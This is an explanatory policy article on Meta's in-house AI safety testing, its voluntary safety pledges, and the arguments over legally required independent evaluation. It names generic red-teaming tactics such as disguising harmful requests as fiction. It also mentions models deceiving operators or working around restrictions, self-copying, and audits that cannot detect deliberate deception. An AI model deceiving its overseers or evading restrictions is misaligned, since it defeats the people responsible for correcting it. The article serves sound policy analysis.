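# Meta's own AI safety testing and voluntary commitments as a substitute for required outside testing

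## Who tests an AI model before release

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, builds large AI models (the Llama series from 2023 and the Muse series since April 2026). Its staff test these models for dangerous abilities before release. The company publishes some of the results, has hired outside firms for further tests, and has signed several voluntary safety pledges since 2023. It also opposes laws that would require outside testing before release. Critics of that position doubt that a company can judge its own product fairly when a bad result would cost it money.

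How well Meta's tests and pledges can substitute for independent evaluation depends on what the testers examine, how they do it, and who sets the terms. "Tested for safety" can mean that the company's own employees questioned a model for a few days, or that people outside the company's control worked on it for months. The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable at the time.

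### What testers look for

Pre-deployment testing finishes before a model's release, when the results can still change or stop the release. Testers check whether the model has enough knowledge of chemistry and biology to help an amateur make a weapon. They measure how well it finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. They test its resistance to misuse, for instance whether it still refuses a harmful request when the user disguises it. They also look for behaviour that could let the model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or working around a restriction.

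Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) names chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control as the most severe risks, and says Meta also tests its models against its ordinary policies on violence, child safety and crime. Meta runs its evaluations both before and after it applies safeguards. The earlier tests show what someone could get from the model by stealing it or removing its protections, and the later ones show what an ordinary user could get.

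*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a long proposal for outside audits of AI companies, recommends a wider scope. Auditors would also examine how well a company guards its models against theft and whether its products foster emotional dependence or self-harm. The paper argues for auditing the whole company because a favourable finding about its best-known product can be true and still mislead if the company runs a riskier model internally. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have an interest in concluding that more are needed. Their account of current practice is nonetheless detailed and often unflattering to evaluators as well as developers.

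### Kinds of test

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way, such as 200 multiple-choice questions on handling viruses, or 40 practice computer systems for the model to break into. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and make models easy to compare. But a model's training data may include the questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. A high score is also only a loose guide to what someone could do with the model in a laboratory.

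Red teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful output or behave badly, to find its weaknesses. If the model refuses to give a poison recipe, a tester might ask for it as dialogue in a novel, or split the request into ten harmless-looking questions. Results depend heavily on the tester's skill. Brundage and colleagues also point out that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do.

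An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with the model and with only existing resources. An experimenter might give 50 biology students a day to plan how to grow a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus, half of them with the model and the web, half with the web alone. Experts then grade the plans without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' grades is the uplift. An uplift study comes closer than a benchmark to measuring what people worry about, but it costs more. A study that finds no difference may also have had too few participants to detect one.

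All of these tests depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that solves two hacking tasks out of 40 at the first attempt might solve 15 once it can run code, read the error messages and try again. Weak elicitation therefore understates risk. Refusals also hide the ability testers are trying to measure, so to measure the worst case they need a version of the model that does not refuse, which usually only the developer can supply.

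Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that training produces), run the model on their own machines and alter it. OpenAI's gpt-oss, from 2025, is an example. If a problem turns up after release, the developer of a closed model can add filters, ban users or withdraw the model. These measures don't work on copies that people have already downloaded, and users can retrain an open model so that it no longer refuses requests. Testing before release therefore matters more for open models, and the most important test is of the model without its safeguards.

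### Four arrangements

In-house evaluation is testing that a model's developer designs, runs and reports itself. Before releasing gpt-oss, for example, OpenAI fine-tuned the model (trained it further) to increase certain dangerous capabilities. It did this to estimate what a hostile user could achieve the same way, and it wrote a risk assessment.

In contracted evaluation, the developer chooses an outside organization to test its model, gives it access and usually pays it. METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under such an arrangement, and based part of its risk analysis on private information from OpenAI about the capabilities OpenAI expected next. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) distinguishes engagements that a company opts into from those it commissions and pays for, and finds that the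 company controls the terms of both, so its control does not depend on payment.

In voluntary government testing, a public body tests the model instead of an outside firm. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, the two bodies found safety problems that the developers fixed before launch. This is probably the best evidence that outside testing adds something to what developers find themselves, though it comes from two companies that chose to take part.

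Legally required testing or auditing is much more common outside AI. The United States began requiring approval before drugs could be sold only after a 1937 medicine, sulfanilamide, killed over 100 people. Drug makers still run and pay for most of their own trials, but a regulator decides what evidence is enough and can refuse the product. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models falls between voluntary and required testing. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must then undergo independent external evaluation, at least where they can find qualified assessors. Meta had not signed by January 2026, though many other developers had.

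Strictly defined, independent evaluation is testing by a body whose access, choice of tests and freedom to report do not depend on the developer's goodwill. None of the four arrangements guarantees this. A government institute has public funding and its own experts, but under a voluntary scheme it can test a model only if the developer invites it to. A legally required auditor may still depend on the company if the company chooses and pays it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which examines joint testing exercises between countries, likewise treats independence as a property of the whole arrangement, not just of the evaluator.

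### Five questions about independence

Most of the details that recur in the auditing literature fall under five questions: who chooses the tests, what access the tester has and when, who pays, who may publish, and what happens if the result is bad.

Whoever chooses the tests decides which harms to test for and what score counts as passing. A tester who may only rerun the company's chosen tests can catch misreported results but can't check for harms those tests miss. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and to change the scope as they go, since some problems appear only partway through an audit.

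Testers can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written chain of reasoning. White-box access adds the parameters and internal activations. As of January 2026, most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and those given access before launch rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. Some were allowed very few queries, or had their earlier results invalidated when the developer updated the model during the evaluation. Companies often declined to promise that they would not train on the testers' questions.

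The depth of access limits what a tester can conclude. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months with limited access and take most of the company's statements at face value. They can find glaring failures, but not gaps between what the company documents and what it does. At the next level, they spend months, interview staff and repeat a sample of the company's evaluations, which is enough to catch a company that reports only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues consider the third level very difficult today and the fourth, which aims to detect deliberate deception, infeasible.

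In-house teams can see everything, start earlier, and generally have far more computing power and staff than outside testers. An independent tester with only a customer's access may well learn less about a model than a conscientious employee does. The choice is therefore often between in-house testers, who know more, and outside testers, who have less reason to overlook problems. Giving outsiders deep access is the main proposal for combining knowledge with independence. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to a version of this, in which independent evaluators work inside the companies with privileges like those of employees and access to models before deployment. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* is sceptical, arguing that evaluation inside a company and on its terms invites capture, meaning that the evaluator comes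 to serve the company's interests.

Money raises the same worry, because philanthropists and the AI companies themselves now fund most outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. These sums are small for a frontier developer but large for a non-profit with a few dozen staff. Making the fee independent of the result does not solve the problem, because the auditor may still hope for the next contract. In financial auditing, a client that supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees already counts as a threat to independence, and the collapses of Enron and Wirecard showed what can happen when auditors rely on a few large clients. Insurers, an industry levy or a regulator-run fund could pay instead, though there is little evidence yet on how well any of these would work.

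A strict ban on ties to developers would exclude many of the few people with the skills to test models, because they have worked for those developers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) treats a blanket exclusion as impractical and relies more on disclosure. Its minimum terms require evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any reward that depends on the outcome.

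Editorial control matters because most evaluations take place under confidential contracts, and the public usually learns of them through a few lines in the developer's own report. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testers without naming them. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work is a better precedent. METR read an unredacted version of a relevant safety document and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

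A developer that controls publication can also run a test many times and show only the best result. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by random noise, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. Chatbot Arena measures user preference rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies to any test a company can repeat in private.

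Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer does not have to act on a bad result. It may fix the problem, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after the government tests, or release the model anyway. Even establishing that a model has failed can be hard, because companies' own safety frameworks often set very high levels for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about how well their safeguards work. The evaluator also risks losing access to the next model, which gives it a reason to soften its findings. A drug regulator faces no such pressure from a single applicant, and its refusal keeps the product off the market. What happens after a bad result seems the most important of the five questions for comparing pledges with laws. A company could in principle grant the other four voluntarily, but it cannot credibly give up its power to overrule the result unless someone else can hold it to that.

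### Meta's models, 2023 to 2026

Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in 2025, all with open weights. It then rebuilt its AI effort under a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, which released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without making the weights public. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* describes a reasoning model that can use software tools and coordinate several agents.

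Muse Spark 1.1 followed on 9 July with large gains in coding and in operating a computer, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, and version 1.2 came after it. In August Meta returned to open weights on a small scale with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reported that it runs on a personal computer with a single consumer graphics chip. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without its most powerful reasoning mode, which *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (Meta, 2026) promised for "shortly after we finish additional safety testing". Pre-deployment testing therefore delayed part of the release, on a timetable that Meta set for itself.

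Two larger releases followed in October and were still Meta's latest in early December. Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full came out on 12 October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls them the company's most capable models, and Meta offers them only through its own services. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the open version received extra safety training and met the thresholds of Meta's own framework. Meta published detailed results in a model card but said only that the full evaluation report would come "soon", so people could download the weights before outsiders could read that report.

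## Meta's case for testing its own models, and the replies

Meta has argued publicly against mandatory testing since June 2024, when California's legislature was considering Senate Bill 1047. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties, attack public infrastructure or make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They would also have had to send the results to the state, and lying about them would have been perjury, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

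Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, responded to Wiener in a five-page letter. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Sherman's complaints that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and put "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Sherman also wrote that Meta shared the aim of developing the most capable models safely. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

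SB 1047 relied mainly on developers to test their own models, though later drafts added yearly outside audits. So in 2024 Meta was objecting more to being required to test and to legal liability than to outside testers.

On 18 July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, saying that the Code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and included measures that went "far beyond" the AI Act. Kaplan also said it could slow AI in Europe and hurt European companies, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. He did not say which measures went too far. He may have meant independent external evaluation, which the Code asks for and the Act does not, but the Code's copyright chapter may have bothered Meta more. Meta signed none of the chapters, although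 MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) noted that signatories could opt out of individual ones. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the fullest version of the argument on 10 August 2026 in the Meta essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that safety comes from a balance of power, where many people have capable AI and check one another, and that restricting access upsets this balance. He opposes a "rigid process and review timeline" for new models. Instead, he proposes that companies give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

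In September, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg replied in a post that every lab already had the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). But he also endorsed independent evaluators and called for "a larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them. Zuckerberg named no company, but Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*, took this as a tacit criticism of Anthropic, whose critics accuse it of favouring evaluators with close links to it.

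Meta therefore accepts outside evaluation in principle, but disagrees with its critics about whether a law should require it and who should set the terms.

### The developer's knowledge

The simplest argument for in-house testing is that the company that built a model knows it best. Meta mostly implies this rather than stating it. Zuckerberg came closest to stating it in his September remark that each lab has the ability to take its own steps to train safely.

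Meta's description of its advantages in testing its own models is largely right. Its employees have fuller access than outside testers, know what went into the training data, and can repeat a test on the day the model changes.

However, building a language model does not teach anyone how a terrorist might grow a virus. Meta evidently agrees, since its *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) says the company works with external experts "as necessary" when it considers how attackers might misuse its models. Government testers also found problems in Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which shows that a developer's superior knowledge has gaps.

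Critics also doubt that a company will act on what it knows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, alleged that Microsoft gave an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without the approval that internal safety rules required. In an interview that The Markup published, Kokotajlo said companies should not be trusted to follow their own procedures when money, power and reputation are at stake. This is one former employee's allegation about a different company, so it is weak evidence about Meta, but more technical knowledge would not have prevented the failure he alleged.

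On balance, the developer's knowledge is a good reason to keep much of the testing in-house and to give outside testers far more access than they usually get, but it does little to justify excluding them.

### Whether the tests are ready for law

Sherman's letter said that no benchmarks existed for the safety tests SB 1047 envisaged, and that companies and governments were still working out which ones to use. The House Science Committee Democrats made a similar point in their own letter about the bill, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and standards, benchmarks and evaluations "significantly underdeveloped". The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, represents part of Silicon Valley, but this technical judgement was common at the time. A bad test written into law could do damage, because developers would train their models to pass it, the public would be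 reassured when they passed, and the test would probably remain law long after it had stopped being informative.

Senator Wiener answered that the bill only asked large labs to run tests they had already promised the White House. "It can't just be opaque voluntary compliance," he said in GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations*. His reply has some force, because if the tests are too crude for a legislature to require, it is hard to see how they can reassure the public when Meta runs them by choice.

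Meta could respond that a crude test can usefully inform a judgement but would be harmful as a legal pass mark. That seems fair, but it favours laws that require a testing process over laws that fix a score. The EU's AI Act is one such law. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art, but doesn't list the methods. This makes the requirement vague, and in 2025 legal uncertainty became one of Meta's main complaints.

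These two complaints can be consistent. A rule about a new technology tends to be either specific and soon out of date, or flexible and hard to predict. Regulators usually address the unpredictability by publishing guidance that companies can follow to be sure they comply. The Commission intended the Code to be that guidance, and MLex pointed out that by refusing it, Meta took on proving compliance in its own way.

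The argument that evaluation methods are immature was also stronger in 2024 than it is now. Meta now sets its own risk thresholds and tests its models against them before release, so it must consider at least some tests good enough to base decisions on. Evaluations are still unreliable, which is a reason not to write particular scores into law. It is a weaker reason to oppose outside testing, since a second team with different methods may catch what the first one missed.

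### Open weights as outside scrutiny

Meta's most distinctive argument, made in a February 2025 post, is that releasing models openly "enables us to learn from the broader community's independent assessments" of what they can do. This was a serious point for the Llama models, because open release gave researchers more freedom than any contracted evaluation does. They could choose their own tests, retrain the model to remove its refusals, examine its internal activations and publish whatever they found, and Meta could not punish a critic by cutting off access.

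Researchers have to run experiments to find a model's dangerous abilities, because nobody can spot them by reading its parameters the way a programmer can sometimes spot a bug by reading source code. These experiments are expensive for large models. The 816 billion parameters of Muse Spark Open take up about 816 gigabytes at one byte each, so just loading the model takes at least eleven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Researchers can rent such machines, but few university groups could afford to retrain a model of that size.

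The larger problem is that outside scrutiny of open weights starts when the weights are released, and by then the developer can no longer recall them. Zuckerberg's August essay compares open models with open-source software, which has become more secure because many people find flaws and users "easily upgrade" to the corrected version. The comparison fails because some users of a model won't want the upgrade. The owner of a web server installs a fix to get rid of the flaw, but someone who wants a model's help designing a pathogen can keep running the old copy indefinitely. Outside inspection of an open model can therefore make the next model safer, but it can't do much about the one being inspected.

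Zuckerberg's best answer is that defenders get the same model and usually have more computing power. The essay cites Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, which used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. The argument is plausible for cybersecurity, where a model that finds flaws also helps to repair them, often within hours. It is much less convincing for biology, because vaccines take far longer to make and distribute than software patches. For biological risks, the essay recommends tighter control of physical materials and faster development of cures, and says society should adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge". Adjusting at that point would be too late for weights that people have already downloaded.

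This argument lost most of its basis in April 2026, when Meta released Muse Spark but kept the weights private. Outsiders can test only the version Meta serves, on Meta's terms and with its safeguards in place, so they are less able to discover dangers. Keeping the weights private does make it easier for Meta to respond once a danger is discovered.

Zuckerberg never promised to release every model. On a 2024 podcast, he said Meta would hold back a model if its abilities changed so much that open release became irresponsible (Fortune, 2025). He repeated the point in the summer of 2026, saying "It's not that everything we do is open source either" (The Next Web, *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*). This policy is reasonable, but it means the models most in need of scrutiny may be the ones outsiders can't inspect. With Muse Spark Open, the public can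 again inspect one large Meta model, but the more capable Muse Wonder Full is still closed. Chan and Ortutay (2026) quote a critic who values open AI as a protection against hacking but wants support for it "beyond these corporate interests". Scrutiny needs such support too, because the public can't count on a check that exists only when a company's release strategy favours it.

### Liability, delay and competition with China

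In its letter, Meta objected to "disproportionate obligations on model developers", who might be held liable for what other people did with their models. The same liability rule is a greater burden on an open developer because, unlike the developer of a closed model, it can't ban dangerous users. Meta argued that developers would respond by releasing less.

Several groups with no stake in Llama's success at least partly agreed. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but wanted changes to keep it from harming the open-source community. In an August letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open models if they faced liability for later misuse. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that startups would then suffer too, since many can't afford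 to train a model from scratch.

Both sides compared AI developers to carmakers. Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill to making carmakers pay for accidents in cars that drivers had modified. Ahmed Banafa, a professor at San José State University, said a carmaker is liable if its seat belts fail. Which comparison fits depends on where the danger comes from. If a user adds a dangerous ability through extensive training on new data, Midha has a point. If the model had the ability all along and the user only removed its refusals, the developer could have foreseen that and tested for it.

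Senator Wiener amended the bill roughly along these lines, clarifying when another party's changes to a model would end the original developer's liability. Only the state attorney general could have sued, and only over mass harm. Wiener also noted that companies had threatened to leave California over its data privacy law but then stayed.

Events since the veto give a weak test of the predictions. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, forecast in 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed, yet in August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that foreign labs "currently hold several advantages" in open models, which he attributed to restrictions on American training data. Meta had by then closed its own leading model, though no such law was in force. SB 1047 might still have made matters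 worse, but its defeat did not secure American leadership in open models or keep Meta's leading model open.

Zuckerberg writes that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" and that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put US leadership at risk. If the lead is two months, a one-month review would use up half of it. But Zuckerberg also takes credit for delaying Meta's Muse agent by several months to make it safer. A month's delay imposed by a regulator would set the US back no more in a race with China than a month's delay chosen by Meta. He argues for flexibility, since taking longer may be wise when America's lead is comfortable, but waiting may be the bigger risk when the lead is thin. The disagreement is then less about how long testing takes than about who decides when it is worth the time.

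The proposal to share checkpoints weakens the case against required testing, because reviewers who start during training need less time at the end. Sharing checkpoints wouldn't replace a final check, since a checkpoint lacks the later training and the finished safeguards. The proposal also doesn't give the government any power to hold back a release.

### What a company gains by finding a danger

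Zuckerberg's claim that companies already have good reasons to be careful is the most important part of the argument. If it is right, required outside testing adds cost with little benefit.

Zuckerberg wrote in September that people won't use agents that act against them, so "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind". Alignment is the work of making a model behave as people intend. His argument is convincing when the user is also the victim, since an agent that leaks its owner's bank details will lose customers quickly. But someone who wants help attacking a hospital's computers will be satisfied if the agent complies, and the patients are not customers. The August essay defines alignment as helping each person achieve "their goals, not ours", within legal and safety limits. Customers will press Meta hard to serve their goals and hardly at all to maintain the limits, because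 users notice an unnecessary refusal at once and almost never notice a missing safeguard.

Liability is supposed to cover the people whom the market leaves out. Suppose testers find a flaw, and fixing it would delay a launch at a cost of $300 million. If it isn't fixed, it has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would want the delay. But if courts would make the company pay only $10 billion, its expected loss is $100 million, and it saves money by launching on time. These figures are invented, but there is a real gap between damage and liability, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and victims have to show that a particular model contributed to their injury, which is especially hard when anyone can run a copy privately.

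Liability also affects whether a company looks for dangers. Fixing a problem early usually costs less than a scandal. But a written finding may delay the launch, leak to the press, and later help a plaintiff prove that the company knew of the danger. A company that never ran the test avoids all three, unless a court decides that failing to test was negligent. The threat of lawsuits can therefore encourage companies to test but discourage them from writing down what they find.

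Meta's recent history supports both sides. Kitson reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. A settlement that large would make any company take the risk of such claims seriously. But it came more than a decade after both products launched, and after an irreversible catastrophe, a payment that late would compensate survivors but would not have prevented the harm.

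Reputation and competition also create mixed incentives. Business customers may prefer a supplier known for caution. But a company that publishes worrying results can look worse than a rival that never ran the test, and the rival launches first. In a June 2024 open letter, quoted in an analysis of SB 1047 for the California State Assembly, current and former AI company employees wrote that the companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They did not believe special forms of corporate governance would be enough to change this.

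Meta has since adopted an arrangement, described in Zuckerberg's essay, in which its independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This is better than leaving the decision to one person, as Zuckerberg says. But he also acknowledges that Meta is "a founder-controlled company", and he holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors. Wiener argued for legislation on the grounds that nobody knows who will run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they will face. That argument applies to boards as well as to chief executives.

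A legal requirement for outside testing would change these incentives. Companies could no longer choose not to look for problems, and competitors, at least those selling in the same market, would face the same delay. But employees may write less frankly if they expect a regulator to read their notes, and some companies might treat the required test as the most they need to do. These are reasons to design the requirement carefully, but they don't give Meta an incentive to search for bad news about its own models. The lack of that incentive seems to be the weakest part of Meta's case.

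### What the law now requires

Four laws are relevant to Meta's testing. The state laws apply to developers above set levels of size or training compute, which Meta very likely exceeds.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Outside test required before release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Evaluate the most capable models, including by adversarial testing; reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | No |
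| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other state laws, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |

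The EU's evaluation duties apply to Meta whether or not it signs the Code. They cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including those released openly. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer may do the testing itself. The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, but the Act does not require this before every release.

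California's SB 53 is less strict than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. According to a California State Assembly analysis of a July 2025 draft of SB 53, SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down, while the draft only required them to disclose whether they had it. Under the enacted version, developers must state how far they used outside evaluators, but they may lawfully report that they used none. Wiener's office said in a press release on the California State Senate site that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", meaning the testing pledges that Meta and others had made. The law requires large developers to publish and follow documents like Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

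Illinois comes closest to requiring independent evaluation. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers. But the audit does not have to precede any particular release. Meta released eight Muse models between April and October 2026, and a yearly auditor would find most of them already in use.

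## The 2023 White House commitments and how well Meta kept them

Before any of these laws existed, the US government asked AI companies for promises. On 21 July 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. President Biden said the seven companies had a "fundamental obligation" to ensure their products were safe, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023). Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. Senator Wiener was referring to these commitments when he said that SB 1047 only asked large labs to run tests they had already promised.

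### What Meta promised

The commitments take up three pages in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Five of the eight bear on testing.

On red teaming, the companies promised to test their models both internally and externally. For every major public release in scope, they would draw on "independent domain experts" and give significant attention to five subjects:

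- whether the model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to acquire;
- whether it helps people find and exploit software flaws;
- what it can do when connected to tools and physical systems;
- whether it can copy itself;
- bias and discrimination.

The companies agreed to "work toward" sharing what they learn about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other, and to join a forum for doing so. They also agreed to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" by limiting access to employees who need it, storing the weights securely and running a programme to detect insider threats. To encourage outsiders to report flaws, they promised to offer bounties or prizes, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounties.

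The promise to publish reports is the most useful to outsiders. For each significant new release in scope, a company would publish its safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial testing used to judge whether the model was fit to release. The company could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

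The other three commitments concern labelling AI-generated images and audio, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The commitments don't specify what makes an expert independent, how long outside testers should have, what access they should get, who pays them or whether they may publish. They also set no deadline or penalty and name no body to check compliance. The introduction refers to a duty to make products safe before releasing them, but none of the eight commitments obliges a company to delay or cancel a release after a bad result. A company could red-team a model thoroughly, find that it gives real help with nerve agents, report this in general terms and release it anyway without breaking any of them.

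The White House presented the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", not as a substitute for law. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the step had to lead to binding regulation.

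### Which models the promises covered

Under a clause near the top of the text, commitments that mention particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text includes GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan among its examples of that frontier. The clause limits the promises on red teaming, weight security, bounties, labelling and public reports, but not those on information sharing, societal research and social benefit.

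"Current" is ambiguous. It could mean the frontier as of July 2023, which would make GPT-4 a fixed threshold, or the frontier at the time of each release. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the second group of companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. It is unclear whether the new wording also applied to Meta and the other original signatories.

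Llama 2 falls outside all three versions. Meta released it on 18 July 2023, three days before the announcement, and it was much less capable than GPT-4. On MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the largest Llama 2 model scored about 69% and GPT-4 about 86%, according to their developers.

Llama 3.1 405B is harder to judge. Meta released it in July 2024 and reported a score of about 87% on MMLU, roughly level with the original GPT-4. It beat GPT-4 on some other tests, so it probably counts as more powerful overall. But by then OpenAI had released GPT-4o and Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Meta described its model only as competitive with them. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was clearly better than the original GPT-4 but clearly behind the best models of its time.

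| Model | Frontier fixed at July 2023 | Frontier at time of release | Company's own previous best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | No | No | No, released before the pledge |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Llama 4 | Yes | No | Yes |

The document lists the models of its day, so it seems most natural to read its threshold as fixed. If the threshold moved as models improved, the promises would bind only whichever company was in the lead, and Meta might never have released a Llama model that they covered. Even Muse Spark placed only fourth on a widely used capability index at launch, according to *Life After Llama*.

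### Enforcing a voluntary promise

Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) said the commitments provided "some measure of accountability" until binding rules arrived. Most of that accountability comes from publicity, but consumer law could supply some too. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated broken privacy promises as deception. The FTC has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under state law.

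In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook, as Meta was then called, of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so Facebook settled without a fine but had to accept an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. Breaking a public promise can therefore lead to a large penalty, though in this case the penalty came eight years after the original accusation.

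A case about AI safety testing would be harder to win. The FTC would need a specific promise, and "work toward information sharing" is too vague. It would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, but few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's red-teaming pledge. Meta could argue that the commitments didn't cover the model in question. The FTC would first have to learn that Meta had skipped a test, which outsiders may have no way to discover. No regulator appears to have brought a deception case over the White House commitments against Meta or any other signatory. California's SB 53 offers a more direct route because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

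President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the commitments survived because they were the companies' own promises and not part of the order. But political pressure to keep them has weakened. The Biden administration had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, and the official copy of the text is now in an archive of that administration's website.

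The commitments may also be expiring, because the companies intended them to last only until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. Meta could argue that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now cover those issues. That argument would be weak for the commitment to external red teaming, which neither law requires before a release.

### The pledges at Bletchley and Seoul

Meta made further statements at two international summits. Before the first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their policies in nine areas of safety, and Meta published a response. Most of the areas overlapped with the White House commitments, including red teaming, weight security and the reporting of flaws. The main addition was "responsible capability scaling", which means deciding in advance what level of danger would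 make a company add safeguards or stop. Meta's submission mostly described policies the company said it already had, rather than making new promises. Meta and other companies at the summit also supported government testing before release, though how much access they gave Britain's AISI was later disputed.

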